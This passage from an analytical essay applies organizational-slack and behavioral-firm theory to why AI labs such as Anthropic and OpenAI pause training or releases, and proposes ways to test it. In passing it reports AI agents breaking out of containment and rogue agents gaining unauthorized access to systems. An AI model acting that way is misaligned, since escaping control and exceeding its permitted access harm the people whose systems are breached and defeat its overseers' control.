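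If so, Anthropic made the decision by late October, before the planned start. A delay of exactly six weeks that ends in January must begin on or after November 20, so either the run was due in late November or the delay is longer than six weeks. In the first case, the run was at most ten days late when Amodei announced the delay, and the company had at least three weeks' notice to reassign staff and computers. A delay is least disruptive at this point in the schedule.

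Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, makes the more basic objection that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day the run begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would spend the time on the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. A natural gap between runs would look the same to outsiders as a deliberate delay.

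The prospectus is some evidence against this suspicion because, as Tech Trenches accepts, a company risks legal trouble if it misleads investors in one. Anthropic also has outside evaluators with employee-like access, including METR, who could in principle confirm the dates. None of this shows how long the gap would have been without the safety work. Another commenter argued that Amodei had stated the reason so publicly that an employee would probably expose a false one. That may be right, but an employee would be more likely to expose an invented delay than a generous description of an ordinary one.

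The calendar probably made it easier for Anthropic to wait. Its existing products continued to sell, its smaller research projects went on, and no customer had a contract for a model it had not begun to train. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports from the prospectus that a frontier training run can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars. By waiting before the run, Anthropic avoided interrupting one it was already paying for. Anthropic also did not expect the last of the computing capacity under its contracts until December, when the full rate of $3.1 billion a month would begin. If the new model was going to use that capacity, a January start would lose less than six weeks of progress, though Anthropic has not connected the two.

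There was also a safety reason to delay between training runs. Thieves cannot steal weights that don't exist yet, so a lab that wants better protection for its next model should have that protection in place before training begins. An optimizing lab worried about theft would wait between runs even if waiting cost the same at every point in the schedule. The timing of the delay therefore fits both the optimizing and the behavioral accounts of how labs decide.

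A six-week delay would still set a developer back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and Epoch's figure for the median stay at the top, seven weeks, supports him. The delay may also mean more lost progress than it would have a year earlier. ABC News reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the year before. At that rate, six weeks of lost work in late 2026 corresponds to about twelve weeks of work in 2025, not counting what the smaller projects recover.

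Anthropic's treatment of finished models is better evidence of restraint, because release schedules make it harder to stop at that stage. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of its several-month lead. The later pause in general releases also affected launches Anthropic had been preparing. A lab can also stop in the middle of training, as OpenAI did when it halted runs after its agents had broken out.

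Restraint and the calendar both seem to have mattered. Anthropic wanted better security and alignment for its next model, and it could delay the run to get them while few people depended on the date. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do if it found a dangerous ability halfway through a run, or a week before a launch. January will be more informative. If the run starts then with the security work unfinished, the date will have mattered more than the condition attached to it. Another postponement would show that the condition can override the date even when waiting costs more, because the computers will be in place and the staff ready to start.

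## Organizational slack and the cost of stopping

If Anthropic postpones its training run again in January, it will need other work for the computers it has booked, and money to cover any shortfall in what that work earns. Cyert and March called such spare resources organizational slack, which they defined as the difference between what a firm has and what it must pay to keep its members, investors and suppliers from leaving. If a restaurant takes in 100 a week, and its cooks, landlord, suppliers and owner would all stay for a total of 92, it has slack of 8, whether it keeps that money in the bank or spends it on a larger refrigerator than the kitchen needs.

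In standard economic theory, a firm in equilibrium has no slack. Suzuki (2013), in *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning*, points out that even very successful firms keep some. Cyert and March thought slack stabilized firms. Managers let spending grow in good years, which keeps reported results down and slows the rise of the performance target, so they can cut that spending in bad years and still meet the target.

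Under the formula for aspiration levels, slack slows the rise in a lab's target. Suppose a lab has an old target of 75, and it and its rivals each earn 95. If the weights are 0.5 on the old target, 0.2 on the lab's own earnings and 0.3 on its rivals' earnings, the next target is 85. If managers had instead put 10 of the earnings into extra staff and computers and reported 85, the next target would be 83, and they would have something to cut in a bad year.

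In *On the Measurement of Organizational Slack* (1981), Bourgeois listed four other uses of slack that earlier writers had proposed: reducing conflict over goals, reducing the need for information, making new strategies possible and encouraging office politics. At the furniture maker, plenty of cash would calm the quarrel over stock, because the finance department would no longer mind tying up money in it. The company could forecast less accurately which colors will sell, and it could try making beds. Managers might also start fighting over who gets to spend the money.

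Bourgeois complained that people usually discussed slack without trying to measure it, and he proposed measures based on company accounts. Accounts show a lab's cash and debts much better than they show whether it could quickly reassign its engineers.

### Cash, computers, staff and credit

Four kinds of slack matter in a pause. Free cash covers wages and bills while a release is delayed. Spare computing capacity lets a lab repeat tests or retrain a model without taking machines away from customers. Staff who can switch tasks can build the missing safeguards, and a lab that can borrow can keep operating if its cash runs out. A lab cannot quickly turn cash into computers or experienced staff, so it may have plenty of cash and still be short of either.

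Anthropic has a great deal of cash but much less computing capacity to spare. By June 30, 2026, it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to prospectus passages quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic told investors that customers had consistently wanted more than it could supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It spent about $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, less than a third of it on serving customers and most of the rest on training, research and internal use.

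This shortage of computing capacity probably makes a training delay cheaper for Anthropic. If customers are waiting for capacity, Anthropic can sell them some of the computing time that the delay frees, whereas another lab's machines might sit idle. But safety work that needs a lot of computing, such as retraining a model, then competes with paying customers for that time.

Credit may be least dependable when a lab needs it most, because a pause long enough to hurt revenue could also make borrowing more expensive. Rating agencies put Anthropic's bonds one notch below investment grade. Under an agreement with the chip company Broadcom, Anthropic can cover some equipment leases by issuing up to $42 billion in convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. The notes carry 9% interest, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses the agreement's revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic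 discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays a report by Fortune. On the full amount, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year.

### Why a large lab may have little slack

Audia and Greve treated size as protection against failure because a large shipbuilder can survive many bad years. That assumption is less safe for a lab that has committed most of its income in advance. Suppose a large lab takes in 80 and must pay 78, including 70 for computing, while a small lab takes in 12 and must pay 7. The large lab has slack of 2 and the small one has 5. Profit is also a poor measure of slack, because a profitable lab may have committed its profits to new data centers, while a lab that loses money may have enough of its investors' cash in the bank to last for years.

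Anthropic's contracts show how firm such promises can be. The company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, according to a draft prospectus seen by Reuters. About 80% of that was non-cancelable or due regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Anthropic must pay Google the difference if it uses less capacity than it promised. It can cancel most of its agreements with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, at 90 days' notice, but that would give no relief during a six-week pause, which would end before the notice period did.

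By the time Anthropic updated its prospectus, its data center commitments had reached $895.4 billion through 2045. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That would not cover the five deals, let alone wages, so the company is counting on growth. It has some reason to expect growth, since its annualized revenue had risen by $10 billion in a month.

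Anthropic could still easily afford the six-week delay. Even if its computers stood idle, the six-week bill would be about $4.3 billion, or 3% of the $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit it had available on September 30. Lack of money would become a serious obstacle only in a much longer stop.

OpenAI's cloud commitments were even larger, at $1.4 trillion according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025). The article also reported that OpenAI expected an operating loss of $74 billion in 2028, about three-quarters of that year's projected revenue. The Information had reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to use up about $115 billion in cash through 2029. These forecasts are old, and OpenAI has grown fast. A Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) said OpenAI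 told investors in October 2026 that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion.

A company that plans to lose money for years has slack only while investors keep funding it. Expected losses evidently don't prevent short stops, since OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September, and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Slack should matter more when a stop lasts for months. The nearest example is Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back from February to June. Anthropic had over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of that period, which fits the theory, but a lab with less money might have done the same.

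### A reserve that pays for a pause

In the numerical case, the lab with an earnings target of 75 and a 1.5% ceiling on the chance of disaster had no acceptable option. The eight-week delay was safe enough but earned only 68. If the lab also has an unclaimed reserve of 10, managers can take 7 from it to cover the shortfall and choose the delay.

Each week of delay costs 4, so the size of the reserve determines how long the lab can wait before it misses its target.

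| Reserve | Longest delay that meets the target, in whole weeks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 8 |
| 30 | 13 |

After the pause, the reserve is down to 3. If the next model needs another eight-week delay and managers haven't rebuilt the reserve, the lab again has no option that meets both its earnings target and its risk ceiling. It might lower the target or raise the ceiling. An outsider who concluded from the first pause that the lab was cautious could easily be wrong to expect a second.

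The reserve also gives the lab no reason to stop, though it makes the delay affordable. With a ceiling of 3%, the restricted release passes without drawing on the reserve, so a lab that considers that option first will choose it and keep the 10. Only the stricter ceiling rules out the alternatives to delay.

An optimizer ignores the reserve unless it risks running out of money and can't borrow. An extra 10 raises the value of every option equally, so the best one stays the same. If a disaster would cost the lab 1,500, the optimizer delays with or without the reserve. If it would cost 400, the optimizer releases the model fully and keeps the money.

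### Slack that pays for bolder projects

Cyert and March also expected slack to pay for projects that managers would turn down in a tight year, provided someone in the firm strongly backed those projects. Later researchers called this slack search, in which managers try something because they can afford to, without a particular problem to solve.

Suppose the lab's research team asks for the reserve of 10 before the test results arrive. The team wants to build an agent that can work for weeks without supervision, and managers agree because the money is available. When the new model exceeds the 1.5% ceiling under every option except the delay, the lab can no longer cover the shortfall. The agent may also create dangers of its own. Firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model face a similar choice between putting resources into speed and putting them into safety.

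*Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (Nohria and Gulati, 1996) is the best-known evidence on slack and innovation. It covered 264 departments in two multinational companies. Nohria and Gulati asked managers how much their department's output would suffer if it lost a tenth of its staff's time or a tenth of its budget. The smaller the expected effect, the more slack the department had. Innovation was highest in departments with a moderate amount of slack, so the relationship formed an inverted U. Nohria and Gulati's explanation was that people need some slack to experiment, but with a great deal of it they become less strict about which experiments to continue.

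Suzuki cites conflicting studies. In some, firms with more slack took more risks, and in others they took fewer. He notes that combining a helpful effect with a harmful one doesn't explain why the curve points up rather than down, and at least one study of risk taking found one that pointed down. Researchers who study conflicts between managers and shareholders see slack mainly as waste, such as expensive offices and unrelated acquisitions. Bradley (2010), in *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing ‘Tough’ Environments*, describes a similar split over whether slack improves a firm's performance.

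None of these studies measured whether companies stopped dangerous work. Innovation could include a better safety test as well as a more dangerous product. For a lab, it therefore seems more useful to ask who controls the slack than how much there is. A safety team with its own reserve can pay for a delay, but a research team that gets the same money first may spend it on a larger training run.

### The 20% pledge and the reassigned engineers

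In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and created a team called Superalignment to lead the work. In May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to 20%.

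OpenAI had not published a yearly schedule, so a shortfall after ten months did not strictly break a four-year promise. But once the team was gone, nobody had a clear claim to the rest of the computing power. The behavioral theory offers a plausible explanation. Computing power was scarce and other teams wanted it, so the 20% was never really slack, and Cyert and March expected managers under pressure to take resources from departments that cannot easily show what they contribute to profit. Pitelis (2007), in *A Behavioral Resource-Based View of the Firm*, likewise connects a firm's ability to use its slack with rivalry inside the firm. The episode is evidence only about OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, and by August 2026 the company was giving safety and alignment work priority in its secure computing environments.

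Anthropic's record mostly concerns staff reassignments. In April 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. In the autumn it moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train models and run them for users. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said on November 30 that more than 100 others were following, including some senior technical leaders.

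A hundred people are about 2% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. That percentage understates the sacrifice, because few of the 5,300 can do the work of a senior engineer who trains frontier models. The people who moved were probably not spare, either. The April move delayed most new product features, so Anthropic gave up output it wanted.

The November move is harder to interpret. Postponing the training run left some of its intended staff with less to do, so moving them may have required little sacrifice. Or Anthropic may have postponed the run partly because it needed those people elsewhere. Either way, they had plenty of work. Mathur reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei considered typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. If most of the staff return to model-building as soon as the run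 begins, the postponement probably created much of the slack. If they stay while the run is short of people, Anthropic will be giving up staff it could use for the run.

### Public shareholders and the next pause

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after the largest stock-market launch on record. The sale raised $81 billion, of which about $2 billion went to existing shareholders. Seven technology companies, led by Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Anthropic expected to receive about $104.8 billion from both sales after fees and expenses, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026).

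A share sale gives the firm more money, but it also adds investors whom the firm must keep satisfied. By Cyert and March's definition, slack grows only if the money exceeds what the new investors and the firm's other commitments require.

The new shareholders cannot simply order Anthropic to release a model. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect a majority of the board, and the founders' company controls 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). With this much protection from shareholders, managers could use the new cash to fund a long delay.

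Much of the cash may already have a purpose, though. Anthropic's planned uses include operations, computing, hiring and taxes on employees' stock awards. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, carrying a Wall Street Journal report, describes the proceeds as helping to fund about $900 billion of computing commitments. Money that a lab needs for a non-cancelable contract is not slack, even if it is still in the bank.

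Investors also paid for growth that hasn't happened yet. They valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, more than 18 times its annualized revenue in October. They can't vote the managers out, but they can sell, which would lower the value of the staff's shares and make the next share sale harder. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

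Keum and Eggers' findings about earnings forecasts suggest two opposite effects on the targets Anthropic's managers set. The company now has many public shareholders, who may make the targets more cautious, and very large lease obligations, which may work like debt and make the targets more ambitious. If managers promise investors less, a delay is less likely to push earnings below the target.

The events of November do not settle the matter. Anthropic had disclosed a delay by October 26, when it was already rich but had not yet received any of the new money. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, so investors did not obviously punish the delay. But Tech Trenches points out that MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it. Readers of the prospectus also already knew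 about a delay.

Better evidence will come when a pause conflicts with a forecast. If public ownership has added slack, Anthropic should be able to hold back a model during a quarter of disappointing revenue, draw on its cash and keep staff on safety work until it is finished. Leaving some cash uncommitted, or telling investors in advance that its forecasts allow for delays, would also suggest added slack. If shareholders have mainly raised the target, launches should start to bunch before the end of a quarter, and restrictions on models should loosen after weak financial results without new evidence that the models are safer.

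Anthropic will have to publish its results regularly, so outsiders can compare the dates of those reports with the dates of its launches and pauses. They should also compare these launches and pauses with what Anthropic did as a private company, because Amodei says it often gave up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. A change after November 2026 could still have other causes, such as a stronger competitor or a more dangerous model. OpenAI may list its shares as early as 2027, which would provide a second case.

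## Testing the behavioral account against the optimizing one

If OpenAI follows Anthropic onto the stock market, outsiders will be able to compare two labs' launch dates and financial results. They will learn little from the comparison unless they decide beforehand what the optimizing and behavioral accounts each predict. The predictions differ on six questions about a pause.

| Question | Optimizing developer | Behavioral account |
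|---|---|---|
| What triggers a stop? | Any news that makes waiting worth more than it costs, including a forecast | A result that misses a target, such as a failed test or a break-in |
| When does it come? | When the news arrives, unless waiting will soon be cheaper | When somebody notices the missed target, and more readily between runs or where staff have rehearsed a stop |
| How long does it last? | Until another week would cost more than the risk it removes | Until staff finish the first acceptable repair, or for a fixed period |
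| Does the size of a possible disaster matter? | Yes, higher stakes mean a longer or wider stop | Only if managers change their requirements |
| Does the gap with rivals matter? | Only if it changes the lab's prospects or its marginal risk | Yes, even with the same prospects and risk, because it changes what managers count as success |
| What ends it? | The remaining benefit of waiting falls below its cost | The result returns to its target and managers turn to something else |

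The behavioral account predicts a pause after a break-in because the developer has missed a target, and the optimizing account predicts one because the developer has learned something new about the risk. The next table sorts the main decisions of 2026 by which account fits them better.

| Question | Closer to behavioral | Closer to optimizing | Fits both | Fits neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | OpenAI's July repair, after an outage | Anthropic's April security work and November training delay | OpenAI's August and September training pauses, the halt of some Astra work, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic's summer pauses | None |
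| Timing | None | None | The Astra halt, the November delay | OpenAI's slow manual stop on September 20 |
| Length | The July repair | OpenAI's largest run, held back for more evidence about its models | The other training pauses | None |
| Stakes | None | OpenAI's stricter requirements for Astra | None | None |
| Rivals | None | None | Anthropic's February rule about its lead, the November delay, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | None |
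| Ending | The restart after the July repair | None | The restarts after the other training pauses | The model OpenAI discarded in September |

All the behavioral entries come from one episode, OpenAI's narrow repair in July. The optimizing entries come from four decisions at two labs, and in two of them Anthropic acted on a forecast without a failure prompting it. The four-to-one count overstates the support for the optimizing account, because labs choose what to publish, and a stop that anticipates danger is more flattering to announce than one that follows a break-in.

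Two details fit neither account. On September 20, staff were slow to stop a run by hand after an alert. An optimizer that understood the alert would have stopped the run at once, and so would a lab with a practiced routine. OpenAI then abandoned the model involved, although training had correctly penalized its behavior. A lab that settles for the first acceptable fix would have kept the model, as would an optimizer, unless it suspected a problem that its tests could not detect.

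There is little evidence on how labs respond to rivals' releases. OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra six days after the release of Claude Opus 5.5, which Tech Trenches dates to September 22. Evidently, a competitor's new model does not always lead a lab to launch its own sooner. But the behavioral and optimizing accounts can both explain the decision, since OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and GPT-6.1 Astra had failed a safety requirement.

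### Why the same stop fits both accounts

Anthropic's November delay shows why most of the decisions fall in the "both" column. The optimizing account can explain it because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may pause while its rival catches up. The behavioral account can explain it too, because managers who have beaten their target tend to avoid risk, and Anthropic had just completed a record share sale. A lab that is behind has a reason to race under either account, since catching up raises an optimizer's profits and brings a behavioral lab closer to its target.

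A change in behavior can be just as ambiguous. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, in June, applied only if every rival did the same, and that the November delay had no such condition. Anthropic may have come to see a greater danger or a larger lead, or its managers may have felt successful enough by November to accept a delay.

Tokumaru notes in *Innovation and Organization* that someone who sees a firm repeatedly take action A cannot tell whether its rule is "if B occurs, do A" or "if C occurs, do A". For a lab, A might be a pause, B a missed target, and C a rise in expected harm. As long as B and C occur together, observing more pauses will not show which one the lab responds to.

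Sidney Winter, who with Richard Nelson described routines as truces, has complained that economists often count evidence as support for optimization even when rival theories predict it too. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he imagines an economist who looks for hundred-dollar bills on the sidewalk and finds none. The theory of self-interested behavior predicts this result, but so does every rival theory. Similarly, the optimizing and behavioral accounts both predict that labs will pause after accidents, so finding that they do doesn't favor either account.

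One event for which the two accounts' predictions differ widely can be stronger evidence than ten for which they are close. Suppose the optimizing account gives an 85% chance that a lab will pause after a break-in, and the behavioral account gives 90%. An observer who starts out thinking the accounts equally likely, and then sees ten separate break-ins each followed by a pause, should raise the probability of the behavioral account only to about 64%. A single event to which the behavioral account gives a 60% chance and the optimizing account 20% would raise it from 50% to 75%.

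### Cases that would separate them

An outsider could look for labs that face the same stakes but have different targets. Two optimizers would make the same choice despite that difference. Suppose instead that two labs follow the behavioral account, and that both have the three options from the numerical case. Each earned 80 last year, as did comparable labs, but the first had a target of 90 and the second a target of 70. With weights of 0.5 on the old target, 0.2 on the lab's own result and 0.3 on the comparable labs' result, their new targets are 85 and 75. If both labs accept at most a 3% chance of disaster, the restricted release meets the second lab's requirements, while the first has no acceptable option and must look for another or change a requirement.

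Differences between labs' targets are hard to interpret because they may reflect differences in the labs' circumstances. A lab that used to aim higher than another may have better prospects, or may be in decline, and either could change the best decision. The most useful differences are therefore those unrelated to the labs' prospects, such as one caused by a one-time contract that raised one lab's target years ago. Ideally that lab has since spent the money, because a reserve would make a delay easier to afford.

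Comparing labs in equal positions with different routines would also help. In the numerical case, an optimizer with a rehearsed delay procedure prefers delay to a restricted release when a disaster would cost the lab more than 1,200. Without a rehearsed procedure, delay costs another 8, which raises the threshold to 2,000. Between 1,200 and 2,000, two optimizers can therefore behave differently just because one has a procedure. Above 2,000, both optimizers would delay, so a lab that failed to delay for lack of a procedure would be following its routines rather than optimizing. Below 1,200, neither optimizer would delay, so a lab that delayed automatically would also be following its routines.

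Labs also choose which procedures to write, and a cautious lab probably writes more of them. A researcher would learn most from procedures that labs adopted for reasons unrelated to caution, such as a large customer requiring one lab to be able to suspend a product within a day.

A date that stays fixed after conditions change would be evidence of time pacing. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research is a possible test case. If staff finish examining one model in six days and find something worrying in another on day 13, an optimizer would want to shorten the first wait and extend the second. A long run of waits of exactly 14 days would suggest a routine. However, a lab might sensibly keep to a published number because outsiders can check it more easily than a judgment. An unannounced date that stayed fixed would be better evidence of a routine.

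### Friedman's survivors and Winter's answer

Economists have an older reason to doubt that the behavioral account matters. In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that competition makes firms behave like optimizers, however their managers reach decisions. He compared a firm to an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he had worked out the mathematics.

1. Firms decide in many ways, including by habit and luck, and some of their decisions come close to maximizing returns.
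2. Firms that make such decisions prosper and grow, while the others lose resources and need outside money to survive.
3. In time, the surviving firms act as if they had calculated the best course.
4. An economist can therefore predict what they do with an optimizing model.

Alchian (1950) had already described a more modest version, in which the economy selects among the actions firms try in pursuit of profit. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a special issue of a strategy journal, points out that Alchian expected selection to produce relatively better firms, not necessarily optimal ones.

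In his 1964 dissertation, Winter tested Friedman's argument using simple formal models of an industry. He found that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Tokumaru explains that selection first requires firms to behave consistently. If a firm decided at random each year, its success last year would not predict its behavior this year, and competition would have nothing stable to select. Winter therefore gave each firm a lasting rule and distinguished the rule from the action it produces.

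This distinction undermines the inference that firms that survive must be optimizing. In Winter's model, profitable firms grow, firms that lose money shrink, and the industry settles when every remaining firm earns zero economic profit, meaning just enough to stay in business. Several rules can survive there because, under those conditions, they produce the same action as the profit-maximizing rule.

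Suppose three labs each release a model every eight weeks. One calculated that eight weeks is best, one copies the market leader, and one has always done it that way. Competition favors none of them over the others while eight weeks remains the best interval. If a new danger makes twelve weeks best, only the first lab is sure to change, and competition removes any that don't only if the new conditions last long enough. An outsider also needs a change in conditions to identify which rule each lab follows.

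Tokumaru describes further gaps in Friedman's argument. New firms with poor rules can enter faster than competition removes the old ones. Firms that happen to act optimally grow, and their growth changes the price of what they buy, so their actions may no longer be the most profitable. In a simulation by Witt, profit-maximizing firms earned the most but survived less well than some rule-following firms, because they had almost no spare capacity, a form of organizational slack, when demand changed unexpectedly.

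Selection can also be slow or reward the wrong firms. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* cites models in which weaker strategies persist because they became established early, and one by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which the best long-run results come more from lasting luck than from skill. Winter noted that one very good solution can make up for a firm's blunders in other areas. So a lab with an excellent model could keep a poor way of deciding when to release it.

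Friedman's argument seems especially weak for labs deciding whether to stop. He allowed that a losing firm can survive on outside money, and investors have given labs a great deal of it. Disasters are also too rare for competition to select reliably for the safer policy. Suppose one lab always chooses the restricted release, with its 2% chance of disaster, and another always chooses the eight-week delay, with its 1% chance. After twenty launches, the first lab has a 67% chance of having avoided disaster, in which case it has earned 240 more from its launches than its rival. If a disaster would cost a lab 1,500, the delay is the better policy, but competition would more often than not reward the lab that chose the restricted release. Nor could competition favor safer labs after a catastrophe that destroyed all of them.

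Friedman would reply that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic as long as it predicts well. But he also thought that economists had to specify where a theory works. For example, the formula for a body falling in a vacuum predicts the fall of a compact ball from a roof quite well but fails for a feather. Winter wants a theory of the firm to explain when profit maximization is a reasonable working assumption. The assumption may be reasonable for the price a lab charges for an established product, which managers can adjust every month, but poor for decisions about the first model to cross a new capability threshold.

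Winter (1987), in *Competition and Selection*, calls the selection argument an informal "crutch" for theories based on optimization. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, which re-examines both sides, observes that Friedman's essay is still often quoted but Winter's reply is less well known. The reply removes a reason for assuming that labs optimize but does not show that they fail to, so the question has to be settled by evidence.

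### Explaining every outcome afterwards

The behavioral theory has many adjustable parts, including the target, the comparison group, the order in which managers consider options and the point at which they fear for the firm's survival. Critics can argue that no decision could count against the theory, because someone who already knows what a lab did can choose values that fit. For example, that person could explain either risk-taking or caution in a lab that has fallen behind, by saying that its managers were trying to reach their target in the first case and feared for its survival in the second.

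The first part of this charge is right, but researchers can address it by choosing the comparison group, weights and expected effect size before they look at the decision. Some of the theory's predictions are also specific enough to be proved wrong. It predicts that a firm starts searching after it misses a target, and Anthropic's moves in April and November count against that.

An optimizing model gives the analyst similar freedom. In the numerical case, the restricted release is best for any disaster cost between about 667 and 1,200, so an analyst who sees a restricted release can assume a cost in that range and call the choice optimal. The model is testable only if the analyst keeps the same figure for the next decision. If a lab delays one AI model and then fully releases an equally dangerous one under the same conditions, no single figure makes both choices optimal, because delay is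 best only above about 1,200 and full release only below about 667.

### Labs with powerful founders

A founder with enough power can settle a firm's internal conflicts by giving an order. Anthropic's founders control a majority of the votes on most matters, and Dario Amodei announced the November delay himself. Such a lab may resemble a single decision-maker much more than General Motors did.

A founder's control over a lab is a good objection to explaining every decision by conflict between departments, but it does not show that the lab optimizes. Simon's house seller is one person and still satisfices. A founder can likewise set a target, compare the lab with its rivals and accept the first plan that meets both the safety and the sales requirements.

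A founder also depends on what other people report and prepare. Winter describes a wide gap between top managers, who feel the profit motive most strongly, and the routine decisions made lower in the firm. Managers may be wise to leave those decisions on "automatic pilot" because other matters need their attention. At OpenAI, the leaders who later handled the break-ins did not know how significant the May warnings were.

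Founder control should therefore matter most for decisions that reach the founder. If it makes a lab more like an optimizer, stops that reach the founder should respond more to forecasts and the size of the stakes than stops ordered by team leaders in the same lab. The November delay fits this pattern, but so does Anthropic's explanation of its April security work, which began with a conclusion the security team reached.

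### From railroads and radio stations to a few young labs

The railroads, shipbuilders and radio stations in earlier studies operated in established markets, whereas the few frontier labs are young and growing very fast. Estimates from those studies, such as how much machinery a shipbuilder added after a bad year, should therefore not be applied to labs.

Fast growth may also change which target matters. Suppose a lab's old target was 40, and it and comparable labs each earned 80. With the usual weights, its new target is 60, so it can repeat last year's result and beat the target by 20. A lab that keeps growing like this will rarely fall short when judged against its own past. Its managers are more likely to feel they have failed when a rival does better or a safety test goes wrong. The shipbuilders may therefore be a poor guide to such labs, because they reacted to their own past results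 and not reliably to one another's.

Learned habits can also stop working. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a "competency trap", in which a firm does worse after conditions change because it learned so well under the old ones. A developer's habit of repairing its product after a complaint is reasonable for chatbots but much less suitable for agents that can break into another company's systems before anyone complains.

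But the industry's youth does not favor the optimizing account, because an industry too young for labs to have formed stable routines is also too young for competition to have removed the labs that decide badly.

### Relying on what labs publish

Most of the evidence about why labs stopped comes from the labs, which benefit from looking careful. The reasons they give also vary with the audience. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic presented what seems to be the same training delay as a risk when addressing investors in October and as safety leadership in November. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

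Company statements could mislead in favor of either account. A lab may say it weighed the dangers, as an optimizer would, or that a model fell short of a required standard, as a satisficer would, when it reached the decision in some other way. Dates, canceled launches and staff transfers are harder to invent than reasons, so they deserve more weight.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links Anthropic's pause in training unreleased models to two incidents reported in late July, but Anthropic itself had reported three cases of unauthorized access. Both numbers may be correct, depending on what counts as one incident. A researcher studying what triggers pauses would need to define an incident before dating or counting them.

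### A study of release dates

Researchers could begin with public information, listing every major model that five leading labs have released since early 2024. For each lab and each week, they would record whether the lab launched a model, whether a rival had launched one in the previous two weeks, and the lab's lead on an independent index of capability, which is negative when the lab is behind. They would also calculate each lab's usual lead, such as its average over the previous year.

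Let p be the chance that a lab launches a model in a given week. The basic equation is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × rival launched + c × current lead + d × shortfall from usual lead

Here "rival launched" is 1 if a rival has launched recently and 0 otherwise, and the shortfall is 0 when a lab's lead is at or above its usual level. The researchers would also control for differences between labs, the time since each lab's last launch, and the pace of rivals' progress.

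The two accounts predict different values of d. An optimizing lab cares about its current lead because customers do, but customers have no reason to care whether the lab used to be further ahead, so d should be close to zero once the equation accounts for the other factors. Under the behavioral account, d is positive. A lab that usually leads by five points and now leads by two hurries its next launch, even though it is still first. General Motors reacted this way to its falling market share.

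A developer can launch earlier without being less careful, so the researchers should also examine how many days passed between each model's final version and its release, and how long outside testers had access. If a shortfall brings launches forward but leaves testing time unchanged, competitive pressure has affected the schedule but may not have made developers less careful.

The researchers could detect only large effects with these data. Five labs over 150 weeks provide 750 weekly observations. Suppose a rival launch precedes a third of these observations, and a lab otherwise has a 5% chance of launching in any week. If a rival's launch doubled that chance, they would expect about 25 launches in those 250 weeks instead of 12 or 13, a difference they could probably detect. If it raised the chance only to 6%, they would expect two or three extra launches, which they could not distinguish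 from luck. Estimating d would be even harder, because it requires labs with clearly different histories.

Labs may also launch close together because they received new chips at the same time or heard about each other's plans. The researchers could test whether a lab's launches become more frequent in the two weeks *before* a rival's launch. An increase would suggest a shared cause or a leak.

### A study of internal decision records

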